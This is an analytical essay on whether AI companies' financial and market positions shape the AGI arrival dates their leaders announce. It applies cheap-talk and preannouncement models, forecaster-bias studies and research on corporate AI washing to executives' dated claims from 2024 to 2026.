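# How a company's market position relates to the AGI dates it announces

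## The firms, the claim and four possible explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Several AI companies name it as their goal, and their leaders often talk in public about when it will arrive. Some executives give a year, while others discuss AGI at length without giving a date, treat it as a distant mission, or reject the idea. A common suspicion is that these answers reflect financial interests, because a young company that has to raise billions from investors benefits from a near date, while a company that already earns billions from office software or online shopping benefits less. The claim under test is that a firm's market position predicts what its leaders announce about AGI.

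Elon Musk and Satya Nadella illustrate the claim. Musk's AI company, xAI, has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. On August 31, 2026, Musk posted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027; the AI critic Marcus (2026) reproduces the post in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Two weeks later, someone asked Musk how close xAI's coming model, Grok 4.8, was to AGI. He replied that the model to reach it would be Grok 5, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told reporters in November 2026 that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously, and asked what AGI would do to firms, labor and elections. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes the exchange at length, and it contains no date.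 The two men differ in temperament as well as in their companies' finances, so comparing them cannot test the claim.

### What counts as a claim

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or all humans together, at intellectual work. The threshold in Musk's August post, which excludes tasks that involve moving physical matter, is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. In his September reply, Musk used the word AGI but gave no year. The claim that he expects "AGI in 2027 with Grok 5" combines two posts with different thresholds.

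Companies also use the word superintelligence as a brand name, which does not commit them to a date. SpaceX now calls its AI segment "Super Intelligence", and the segment's revenue includes income from leasing computing capacity to other companies (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Microsoft set up a Superintelligence Team in November 2025, and S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) mentions the team as one of the first users of Microsoft's new chips.

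A timeline claim is a public statement of when AGI or something like it will arrive. It may give a year, a probability or only a phrase such as "within a few years". Tying AGI to a named product also counts, because the product's release schedule implies a date. Nadella's remarks about AGI and the economy are not a timeline claim. A count of announced dates leaves out companies that never give a date and so cannot miss one, yet their silence needs explaining.

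### Four parts of market position

Market position covers a firm's need for outside capital, the existing profits it has to protect, how far its models are behind the best ones, and how it sells or releases them. These factors often go together, but the cases where they don't are the most useful for a test.

A challenger is a younger AI developer that depends on outside capital and must win customers, staff and investors from larger firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are the standard examples. A hyperscaler runs very large cloud data centers and funds AI mainly from its existing businesses. This difference in funding became less clear in 2026. Google's parent Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, 121% of the cash its operations brought in. It more than covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's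 free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings, equipment and the like. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, among five heavy spenders (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX), only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. There is still a real difference between these firms and a start-up. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter and could choose to build more slowly and live on its search business. But its managers now have to persuade investors to be patient, which used to be a problem for challengers.

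Existing profits affect a firm's language differently. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year. Google's search business alone took in $63.4 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). AGI could enlarge such businesses or wreck them. A company whose customers are deciding whether to renew their office software has little to gain from telling them that office work will be unrecognizable in two years. It has more to gain from giving the advice in Nadella's December 2026 essay, which was to work out what a task is worth before choosing a model for it (Constantin, *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, 2026).

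Distance from the best models is harder to measure, because laboratories wait a while before releasing their newest systems. Executives sometimes give their own estimates. In September Musk implied that his company, xAI, was behind when he rated Grok 4.7 about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and said that Grok 4.9, two versions later, might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but S&P Global says that Anthropic and OpenAI largely dominate the supply of models.

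How a firm makes money determines what it needs customers to believe. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of their models. Cloud companies sell the computing underneath, and officials at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all told investors that customers who run AI also buy more ordinary cloud services. Amazon's Trainium chips already bring in billions of dollars a year, in large part because Anthropic committed to use 500,000 of them. A cloud company can therefore earn money from AI whichever company's model wins, and whether or not the technology ever amounts to AGI. The publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its trained parameters are public, gives away what OpenAI charges for. It has to make its money from hosting, support or a separate business.

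The table below shows the market position of ten firms. The capital spending figures are the companies' own plans for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks these plans for the four hyperscalers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the figure for SpaceX. The information on SpaceX's 2025 loss and its contract with Anthropic comes from its share prospectus, as reported in Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

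| Firm | Group | What pays for its AI work | How people get its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Challenger | Outside investors, sales of its models | Subscriptions, paid access for developers |
| Anthropic | Challenger | Outside investors, sales of its models; has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing | Subscriptions, paid access for developers |
| SpaceX/xAI | Challenger inside a larger company | Q3 revenue $14.6 billion, net income $4.4 billion, after a $4.9 billion net loss in 2025; capital spending up to $88 billion | Grok, on its own and inside X |
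| Google (Alphabet) | Hyperscaler with a frontier lab | Q3 revenue $127.6 billion, net income $26.5 billion; capital spending $195–205 billion | Gemini, in its own products and its cloud |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | Profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year; capital spending about $170 billion | Copilot products, cloud |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | Retail and cloud businesses; capital spending about $220 billion | Cloud, including its own Nova models |
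| Meta | Hyperscaler without a large cloud business | Advertising; capital spending $135–145 billion | Consumer apps; its earlier Llama models were open-weight |
| Alibaba | Cloud company and open-weight publisher | Online retail and cloud businesses | Qwen models, many of them open-weight |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight publisher | Began with money from a Chinese hedge fund | Open-weight models, paid access |
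| Mistral | Open-weight publisher and challenger | Outside investors | Open-weight models, paid products for companies |

Several of these firms belong to more than one category. Google has a hyperscaler's income and a frontier lab (one that works on the most capable models of the day), so it matters whether a statement comes from the head of the lab or from the people who talk to shareholders. Alibaba gives away model weights but also rents out the computers that run them, so releasing weights costs it much less than it costs Mistral.

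SpaceX is the most awkward case. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that its AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter and spent $16.4 billion on capital projects. The company attributed the growth mainly to new cloud contracts, its purchase of the coding tool Cursor and wider use of Grok. Gerut lists Anthropic and Google among those leasing its computers, so SpaceX now makes money when xAI's rivals need more capacity. It has also turned a profit, but it is probably still a challenger. An analyst whom Gerut cites expects its debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, and a company with debt growing that fast depends heavily on what lenders and shareholders believe about the future of AI.

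### Four explanations for the same pattern

If challengers do announce earlier and more definite dates than hyperscalers, at least four things could explain this, and more than one can apply to the same firm.

The most common explanation is incentives, meaning that firms shade their dates toward whatever helps the business. SpaceX told prospective shareholders in May 2026 that AI made up 93% of its potential market, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), and a market of that size is easier to believe in if AGI is close. If the incentive explanation is right, dates should change with a firm's finances, moving earlier before a fundraising round and softening once profits arrive. Statements to investors should also be bolder than statements that carry legal liability, and bolder than what the same executives say in private. The explanation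 would be weaker if a firm kept the same date through a large change in its finances, or if internal plans that later came to light matched the public date.

An early date can attract investors and staff, but it can also frighten customers, invite regulation and give shareholders grounds to sue. Someone can therefore find an incentive for any statement after the fact, so the direction each explanation predicts has to be fixed in advance. The 2026 accounts make such predictions possible. If the dates depend mainly on a company's need for capital, Alphabet should have begun to sound a little more like a challenger once its free cash flow turned negative, and Microsoft, the one heavy spender still generating spare cash, should have changed least. If they depend mainly on existing profits, neither should have changed much, because both still have a great deal to protect.

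The selection explanation is that people who already expect AGI soon are the ones who found challengers, invest in them and take jobs there. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to leave a secure job at a cloud company for a start-up whose plan depends on AGI arriving sooner. Investors then select further, because they hear many founders and fund the ones whose story justifies the price. As a result, the firms that most need capital have the earliest dates, even though everyone in the industry may be sincere.

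Selection and incentives differ in the order of events. Under selection, the belief comes first, so founders should have expected AGI early before they had anything to sell, and should still expect it early after their companies become rich. Junior staff with no public role should give similar dates when asked anonymously. It would count against this explanation if a founder expected AGI in several decades, started a company and then began to expect it in five years, unless a technical result in between could account for the change. It would also count against it if an executive left a challenger for a hyperscaler and stopped giving dates within a month of moving. The second case would show that something other than belief determined what the executive said publicly, even if the executive's beliefs had not changed.

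The information explanation is that a laboratory sees its own results months before anyone else. If those results are startling, the firms with the strongest models will expect AGI sooner than outsiders do, and with good reason. If this explanation is right, a firm's dates should depend on how close its models are to the best and have little to do with its funding. Google should give dates similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a richly funded firm with weaker models should be more cautious. The gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts should also narrow each time a model becomes public, and insiders' forecasts should prove more accurate.

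Musk's September posts fit the information explanation badly. In the same set of replies, he placed xAI's current model behind the leaders and said xAI's model after next-but-one would reach AGI. Musk knows how much computing power xAI has on order, which is a kind of private information, but his rivals know their own orders too, and their models were ahead. Because the posts come from one executive, they count against the explanation for xAI but are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. Evidence that outsiders with no access to unreleased models forecast just as well would weaken the explanation more in general.

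Another possibility, the definition explanation, is that firms disagree less about the future than about what "AGI" means. A person who uses the term for software that does most office tasks can sincerely give an earlier date than a person who requires new scientific theories or a robot that can repair a sink. In his August post, Musk explicitly set aside physical work. In his November remarks, Nadella described AGI as something around which a whole political economy would have to organize itself. This describes AGI's consequences and could apply to several levels of ability.

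Asking executives when AI will do a particular job without help would test whether differing definitions of AGI explain the gap between challengers' and hyperscalers' dates. Definitions would explain most of the gap if the two groups gave similar years, but little of it if their answers were still years apart. Firms also choose their own definitions, and a company has an incentive to lower its threshold as a promised year approaches, or to raise it when reaching AGI would put it at a disadvantage under a contract. Each date therefore needs to stay attached to the definition its speaker used at the time.

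### Why a biased claim can still be accurate

Whether position shapes a claim and whether the claim is wrong are separate questions, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *B* be the year in which a speaker honestly expects AGI, *s* the number of years the speaker adds or subtracts for business reasons, and *T* the year in which AGI, on the speaker's own definition, arrives. The announced year is then *A = B + s*, and its error is

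*A − T = (B − T) + s*.

If a chief executive privately expects AGI in 2032 but announces 2029 to please investors, the bias, *s*, is −3 years. If AGI arrives in 2029, the biased announcement was exactly right, and the honest forecast would have been three years late. If AGI arrives in 2035, the bias doubled the error from three years to six. An executive with no bias can miss by just as much. A firm's motive to name an early year is therefore a reason to give its announcement less weight as evidence, but not a reason to believe that AGI is far away.

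Selective publication can also bias the published dates, even if no one shifts a date. Suppose every executive has an honest forecast but publishes it only when it suits the company. Each published date then has *s* equal to zero, but the set is still skewed because executives with inconvenient forecasts kept quiet. Comparing each announcement with the executive's private belief would not reveal this.

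A missed date doesn't establish a motive either. Marcus points out that Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, and regards the newer forecast as essentially the old one with the date pushed back. The miss shows that Musk was wrong, but a sincere enthusiast would have missed the date too, and both enthusiasm and salesmanship would produce a run of misses in the same direction. Telling them apart takes evidence about what the speaker believed at the time, such as private forecasts or large sums spent on the assumption that the date was right.

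## What economics predicts about early announcements, and what other markets show

Economists have studied early promises in markets where the evidence is better than for AI. Researchers can check economic forecasts against each year's results, promised software release dates against actual ones, and listed companies' statements about AI against their patents. Predictions about which kind of firm should promise most differ between economic models, and the data support some models much better than others.

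### When a costless claim carries information

When an executive names a year for AGI, the claim is what economists call cheap talk. The executive gives up almost nothing at the time by making it, listeners can't check it, and it matters only because they may act on it. Listeners should sometimes, but not always, ignore cheap talk from someone with something to gain. In an example from a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a job applicant tells an employer that he is a good worker. Good and bad applicants both want the job, so both say this, and the employer learns nothing.

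Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a speaker and a listener whose interests differ but overlap. The speaker knows a number that the listener doesn't, and the listener's decision affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior, the speaker divides the possible numbers into ranges and sends a vague but informative message that reveals only which range contains the true number.

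Suppose a chief executive knows when AGI will arrive, and investors know only that any date in the next 20 years is equally likely. Investors want to act on the true date. The executive wants them to act as if it were three years earlier, because they would then invest more, but not ten years earlier, because they would want results too soon. If the executive announced exact dates, investors would learn to add three years, the executive would respond by subtracting more, and investors could no longer rely on exact dates. They can still rely on two vaguer messages, "within 16 years" and "later than that". Investors who hear the first act on its midpoint, 8 years, and those who hear the second act on 18. If AGI is exactly 16 years away, the executive would like investors to act on 13, which is equally far from 8 and 18. If it is sooner or later than that, the executive prefers the message that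 is true.

If the executive wanted to shift investors' expected date by only one year, three different messages could still be credible. For a shift of five years or more, no message could be, and investors would be right to ignore everything the executive said about dates.

One of the two messages in the example is also more informative than the other. "Within 16 years" covers four fifths of the possible dates, while "later than that" narrows them to a four-year window. Listeners learn little from a claim that suits the speaker's interests and much more from one that goes against them. A challenger that said AGI was decades away would deserve more attention than one that said it was close. An office software company that said AGI was two years off would also deserve more attention, if its interests do favor caution.

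Real executives are more precise than this model predicts. Musk, for example, said the end of 2027 rather than "fairly soon". One possible reason is that missing the date damages the speaker's reputation or invites a lawsuit. When false statements carry such penalties, speakers can give exact but exaggerated figures, and experienced listeners can subtract the usual exaggeration. Another possibility is that some listeners simply believe the stated date. The model also assumes that listeners know how far the speaker wants to sway them, which investors in AI companies can only guess.

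### Promising a product early

When an executive gives a date for AGI that their own company is supposed to build, they are also promising a product. A firm's public promise of a product well before anyone can buy it is called a preannouncement. A preannouncement can win customers from rivals, but it can also lead the firm's own customers to delay buying its current products.

Imagine a market of 100 buyers in which a credible promise persuades one in ten to wait for the new product. A firm with 5 customers gives up half a sale today, on average, and takes nine and a half from its rivals. A firm with 80 customers gives up eight of its own sales and takes only two. On these numbers, small firms should promise early and dominant ones should keep quiet. But suppose a rival is about to launch a product that would take 30 of the dominant firm's customers. If a promise persuades half of them to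 stay, the dominant firm keeps 15 customers and delays eight sales, so it has a strong motive to make the promise. The theory therefore doesn't predict which kind of firm will promise earlier, because that depends on how many sales each has to lose and how soon a rival could take them.

The effect is stronger for products that become more useful as more people use them, such as operating systems. *Vaporware* (Levy, 1996) describes a 1986 model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in which a firm announces a new product that is incompatible with the existing one. Some buyers wait for the new product, which helps it build a user base. Every announcement in that model is true. Levy, who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to know when a firm would announce a false date.

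In Levy's model, two firms sell nearly identical products. Firm A will release a better version in period 3, 4 or 5, and buyers don't know which. Firm B will never release one. If buyers knew the date, the firms would split the market and sell at cost until the period just before the upgrade, when everyone would buy from firm A to be on the winning side and firm A could charge more. Firm A can therefore gain by announcing period 3 when its upgrade is due in period 5, because it collects the higher price early. It also announces period 3 when that is the true date.

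The lie works only if buyers are likely to believe it. When the promised period passes without an upgrade, they lower their estimate of the firm's honesty, and its next announcement influences them less. Levy concludes that a firm that lies successfully uses up the reputation it earned by telling the truth. For AGI, this means a laboratory that has missed few dates has more to gain from announcing a false date than one that has missed many. Levy's account also does not easily explain why anyone would still respond to an executive who has missed several dates.

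Levy's paper is theoretical, but it mentions two real disputes, both about dominant firms. A central accusation in the US government's antitrust case against IBM was that the company announced new computers early in their development, which kept customers from buying rivals' machines. In the 1990s, opponents of a settlement between the government and Microsoft made a similar accusation about software. In October 1990, *PC Week* reported that Microsoft's operating system DOS 5.0 might be out as early as the first quarter of 1991, and it came out in June. A delay of a few months doesn't show that anyone lied. The cases show that large firms had a plausible motive to announce products early. But antitrust lawyers pursue firms with market power, so court records can't show whether small firms do it more often.

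The argument about lost sales applies less well to AI. Companies mostly charge for their models by the month or by usage, and subscribers usually get the new version when it arrives, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 has little reason to cancel a chatbot subscription today. Long contracts for office software are an exception, which matters more to Microsoft than to OpenAI.

Investors and staff probably resemble Levy's buyers more than chatbot users do. An engineer paid partly in shares wants to work for the laboratory that will win, and a fund that can back only one or two laboratories wants to include the winner. If they believe one company will reach AGI first, they may join or invest in it in advance, and their work and money make that outcome more likely. Challengers have more to gain from this than hyperscalers do.

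### Forecasters who want attention

Professional economic forecasters offer a closer comparison, because they publish numbers that can later be checked. The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than almost any single forecaster's, and anyone can look it up. Yet many forecasters publish numbers far from the average year after year. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of customer. People who use forecasts heavily keep track of each forecaster's accuracy, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. To attract occasional users, a forecaster has to be right when others are wrong, which requires publishing a different number from theirs.

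In a working-paper version of the model, Laster and colleagues express this as a forecaster's pay. All the forecasters agree on *f(x)*, the probability that the outcome will be *x*, and *n(x)* of them predict *x*. Those who turn out to be right share publicity worth *P*. Each forecaster also loses pay for being wrong, in proportion to the square of the error. The expected pay for predicting *x* is

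*w\* − s(μ − x)² + bP f(x)/n(x)*,

where *μ* is the average outcome, *s* is how much the employer cares about accuracy, *b* is how much it cares about publicity, and *w\** is a constant.

Suppose ten forecasters agree that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in year 1, 20% in year 2, 30% in year 3 and 40% in year 4. Those who name the right year split a prize of 100 equally, and at first there is no penalty for a wrong answer. If all ten named year 4, the most likely year, each would expect to win 4 (40% of 100, split ten ways). Anyone who switched to year 1 would have a 10% chance of winning the whole prize, and so would expect to win 10. Forecasters keep switching until one names year 1, two name year 2, three name year 3 and four name year 4. Each then expects to win 10, and nobody can gain by switching. All ten hold the same belief, but a reader of their published dates would think they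 disagreed.

Now suppose each forecaster loses 2 for every unit of squared error. The average arrival date is year 3, so a forecaster who names year 1 risks the largest errors.

| Year named | Chance | Forecasters with prize only | Expected prize each | Expected squared error | Expected pay once the penalty starts | Forecasters after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
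| 2 | 20% | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 30% | 3 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 40% | 4 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The forecaster who predicts year 1 now has an expected payoff of zero. Switching to year 3 means sharing the prize with three others but still yields 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. The forecaster therefore switches, and nobody predicts the earliest year.

If only five of the ten face the penalty, the original pattern of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can return, but only if the person naming year 1 is one of the five who face no penalty, because anyone else would name a different year. Laster and colleagues prove more generally that, in a large group of forecasters, those whose employers care most about publicity make the predictions furthest from the average.

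They tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth for the years 1977 to 1996, which 129 organizations had submitted to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. They expected manufacturers, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay close to the average. They expected independent consultants, who live off their reputations, to stray furthest. The results matched:

| Employer | Average distance from the consensus, in percentage points of growth |
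|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Econometric modeling firms | 0.43 |
| Other organizations | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |

Departing from the consensus usually made forecasts less accurate. Between 1977 and 1995, the consensus beat all but one of the 38 organizations with long records, and its typical error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Four organizations beat it in the first half of the period, but none of them did in the second.

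This is good evidence that an employer's business affects how unusual its forecasts are, but it doesn't show that the business determines whether they are high or low. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus and less than 1% of the variation in direction. Laster and colleagues point out that their categories didn't separate firms that gain a lot from strong growth from firms that gain little, so they may have missed a bias toward good news. They cite a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito that found such a bias in exchange rate forecasts. In that study, it was clear whether importers or exporters would gain from a change in the yen, and forecasters tended to predict what would help their employers.

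The publicity model therefore predicts that attention-seeking firms will announce AGI dates far from the average forecast, and some of those dates could be much later than average. A critic who says AGI will never come also stands out. Two features of AGI that are outside the model probably favor early dates. Someone who names 2027 can collect the prize 18 years sooner than someone who names 2045. A challenger also has to raise its next round of funding long before 2045.

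Laster and colleagues also discuss what they call the Rolodex hypothesis, that journalists like to have a reliable optimist and a reliable pessimist to call, so an extreme forecaster can get attention without ever being right. Such forecasters would always be early or always late, whereas under the prize model a forecaster has no reason to stay on the same side. Musk's record looks more like the Rolodex pattern, though it also fits sincere optimism, and overconfidence could explain the economists' forecasts too.

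Another problem with comparing employers is that bold people may choose to work for themselves. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, followed the same forecasters over time and found that they became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and better established. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), the data were *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts from 1971 to 1992, by 118 economists and 15 computer models. National output often grows only 2 or 3%, and each extra ten years of experience put a forecaster's growth prediction 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus.

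Age was probably not the main cause. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little, but 11 people founded consulting firms under their own names during the period, and their forecasts moved much further from the consensus. A fixed taste for bold predictions can't explain a change in the same people. But 11 is a small sample, and economists may start their own firms just when they become more confident in unusual views. Someone who leaves a large technology company to found an AI laboratory is in a similar position to these economists.

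*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, repeated Lamont's test on the bank's own survey and got results that contradicted his. The paper argues that the results may differ because *Business Week* published names beside individual forecasts and the Philadelphia survey doesn't. If so, forecasters become bolder when boldness can win them attention, and we would expect AI executives to give more cautious dates in anonymous surveys than on stage.

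### Raising money by talking about AI

When companies announce AGI dates, they are speaking to potential investors and lenders as well as to customers and journalists. Recent research on Chinese companies deals directly with investors and lenders. It studies "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much a company does with AI. The firms studied are mostly ordinary businesses, and their claims are more about what they have already built than about what will exist in 2030. But the studies compare what companies say with what they do, which few people have managed for AGI.

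In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) studied non-financial companies listed in mainland China from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. They scored each company's talk by combining the frequency of AI terms in its financial reports with an AI model's rating of how exaggerated its investor slides were. They scored its actions from its patents on core algorithms, its spending on AI assets and the share of pay going to key technical staff. More talk did not predict more action later. The gap between the two was wider in companies that had trouble raising money, as the incentive explanation predicts.

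The exaggeration also appears to have worked for a while. Shares of companies with high scores did unusually well for three to six months and then unusually badly over the next six. Long-term investors such as social security funds reduced their holdings, partly because of what they saw when they visited the companies. Wen and Guo built on Li's 2025 study of US companies, which also found that AI talk lifted share prices briefly and barely predicted later hiring of AI staff.

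A company that wants to sell new shares would benefit most from exaggerating during those first few months. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites evidence of this timing from Anand and colleagues (2025), who found inflated AI claims concentrated just before companies issued shares. This is close to the right test for AGI dates, but a company might also have more real news to report before it raises money, so the timing is convincing evidence of exaggeration only for claims that later proved inflated.

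In their detection study, Wen and Guo write that sophisticated firms keep the language of their annual reports legally cautious while making bolder claims in promotional material, investor videos and social media. To detect this exaggeration, they assembled 88,412 sets of company reports, images and videos from 4,892 Chinese companies and trained a system to check whether the images, videos and patent records supported each claim in the text. It scored 17.4 percentage points higher on their measure than the best system that read only text. This suggests that the other channels contain information about exaggeration that annual reports lack, although the study doesn't measure how much bolder the average company is outside its reports.

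Lenders also respond to AI washing, but they can change their minds. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, identified Chinese companies that talked about AI more than their AI patents would justify. Before 2021, these companies borrowed more cheaply than others. Then China's 14th Five-Year Plan made AI a national priority, which gave lenders a reason to look more closely. Afterward, their borrowing costs rose by 0.125 to 0.193 percentage points relative to other companies'. This increase was about a tenth of the average borrowing cost in the sample, and it removed most of their advantage. It was larger for companies followed by more financial analysts.

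These results support the idea in cheap-talk models that listeners discount what a speaker says once they understand the speaker's motive. They also suggest that discounting takes time and effort. Investors can visit a factory that is supposed to use AI, or count a company's patents. They may take longer to discount a prediction of AGI in 2029 than a claim about an existing product, possibly until the date arrives, because there is no AGI to inspect yet.

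Companies may exaggerate most when they are moderately behind the technological leaders. Xu and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues that found an inverted U between AI washing and the technological gap among firms, but give no figures and don't explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that leaders can show real products, while companies far behind would not be believed. If the pattern holds for AI laboratories, the boldest dates should come from firms close enough to the leaders to claim that they will soon catch up. xAI was in that position in September 2026, by Musk's own ratings.

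Patents are a crude measure because companies can do serious AI work without filing any, and AI laboratories often publish their work or keep it secret instead. Exaggeration is also far from universal. In the estimates that Wen and Guo collect, about 11% of quarterly observations of US companies and 12–15% of those of Chinese companies show a marked gap between talk and action. The biggest AI firms are also atypical, because a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centers is clearly acting on its talk about AI, even if it skews the AGI date it announces.

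### Predictions for AI companies

No controlled experiment settles whether a company's need for money changes the dates it announces. Researchers would have to assign that need at random and compare what executives said, which they couldn't do with real AI laboratories. Laboratory games have found that people often avoid lying even when they would face no penalty for it, but the players don't have thousands of employees and a funding round to consider. The Five-Year Plan that Xu and colleagues studied was a natural experiment on listeners, since it changed how closely lenders checked companies' claims. The closest thing to a natural experiment on speakers is Lamont's group of 11 economists who went into business for themselves.

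Researchers could at least run a randomized trial that shows investors the same business plan with different AGI dates and asks how much they would invest. This would test whether an earlier date attracts more money, but not whether executives choose their dates for that reason.

The prediction that publicity-seeking firms will stray further from the average has the best support, because it is based on two decades of forecasts and a comparison across employers. Evidence from Chinese companies supports the prediction that firms short of money will exaggerate, but it is an assumption that firms that exaggerate their existing technology will also name early AGI dates. The preannouncement models are the least useful here, since in them both small and dominant firms have a reason to promise early. In the table, "average forecast" means the average of outside forecasts that use a similar definition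 of AGI.

| Type of firm | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger with leading models (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Exact dates, earlier than the average forecast, with the boldest claims before fundraising | Dates near the average, or no change around fundraising |
| Challenger somewhat behind the leaders (xAI) | Even bolder dates than the leaders give, repeated after a miss | More caution than the leaders show |
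| Hyperscaler with a frontier lab (Google) | Dates from the head of the lab, who competes for staff and attention; few from executives who address shareholders | The same dates from both |
| Hyperscaler that sells cloud services or office software (Microsoft, Amazon) | Few dates, unless a rival is about to take its customers | Early, exact dates without such a threat |
| Open-weight publisher that needs investors (Mistral) | A position far from the average, which could be very early, very late or "never" | A conventional date close to the average |
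| Open-weight publisher with another source of money (Alibaba, DeepSeek) | Few exact dates, because it gains little from naming one | Frequent early dates with no fundraising or customers at stake |

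## The dates that challengers give

If the incentive explanation is right, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI should give exact, early dates and make their boldest claims just before fundraising. Leaders of all three companies have named years. But their milestones range from AI that can assist a researcher to AI that is smarter than everyone on Earth combined, and the same person often changes milestone between interviews. The table lists their main claims since April 2024, along with one from Safe Superintelligence, which had no product at the time.

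| Date | Speaker and venue | Milestone | When | Money or product nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk, interview with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund | AI smarter than any one human | Probably around the end of 2025 | xAI's $6 billion funding round in May |
| January 2025 | Altman, blog post | Knowing how to build AGI | No date in the post; he told Donald Trump it would come within his term | Stargate data center plan, January 21 |
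| January 2025 | Amodei, *Wall Street Journal* interview at Davos | Models better than people at almost everything | Two or three years | Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, letter to the White House science office | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | The same round, announced that week |
| September 2025 | Altman, *Die Welt* interview | Models that do things people can't | By 2030 | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion |
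| October 28, 2025 | Altman and Jakub Pachocki, livestream | AI research intern; fully autonomous AI researcher | September 2026; March 2028 | OpenAI's restructuring |
| November 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, podcast | AI that learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | 5 to 20 years | None |
| January 2026 | Amodei, Davos panel | AI doing most or all of a software engineer's work | Perhaps 6 to 12 months | Anthropic's $30 billion round in February |
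| February 2026 | Altman, summit in New Delhi | More intellectual capacity inside data centers than outside | Possibly by the end of 2028 | OpenAI's $110 billion round that month |
| July 2026 | Musk, *Economist* interview | AI that exceeds all human intelligence combined | About five years | SpaceX's share listing in June |
| August 2026 | Altman, *TIME* interview | OpenAI declaring internally that it has AGI | By December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, released the next month |
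| August 31, 2026 | Musk, post on X | Superhuman AI at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | None |
| September 3, 2026 | Greg Brockman, press briefing | AGI | Already here, in his personal view | GPT-6 Astra, released that day |
| September 14, 2026 | Musk, replies on X | AGI | With Grok 5; no date | Grok 4.8, about to finish training |

The last column is weaker evidence than it seems that companies time their claims around funding rounds and launches. A company with six evenly spaced rounds or big launches a year is never more than about a month from one, so almost anything its chief executive says will fall near some event. The evidence would be stronger if claims became bolder as a round approached and softened afterward.

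### xAI

Musk's claims concern four different milestones. In April 2024 he compared AI with any one human. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him telling *The Economist* in July 2026 that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years, which is a much higher bar. But the article's headline leaves out "the sum of", and so does the Chinese transcript *马斯克最新访谈* (赵). Someone who read only the shortened version would wrongly conclude that Musk had postponed his date for human-level AI from 2025 to 2031.

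The July forecast is also consistent with his August post about digital tasks. AI could beat people at everything they do on a computer by the end of 2027 and still fall short of humanity's combined intelligence until 2031. The gap of more than three years is strange, though, because AI research is mostly digital work, and superhuman AI researchers would presumably speed up later progress.

Musk didn't define AGI when he linked it to Grok 5 in September, and he was also promoting other unreleased models. According to IT之家, he said Grok 4.8 would bring clear improvements and Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. He had earlier said that Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training that week.

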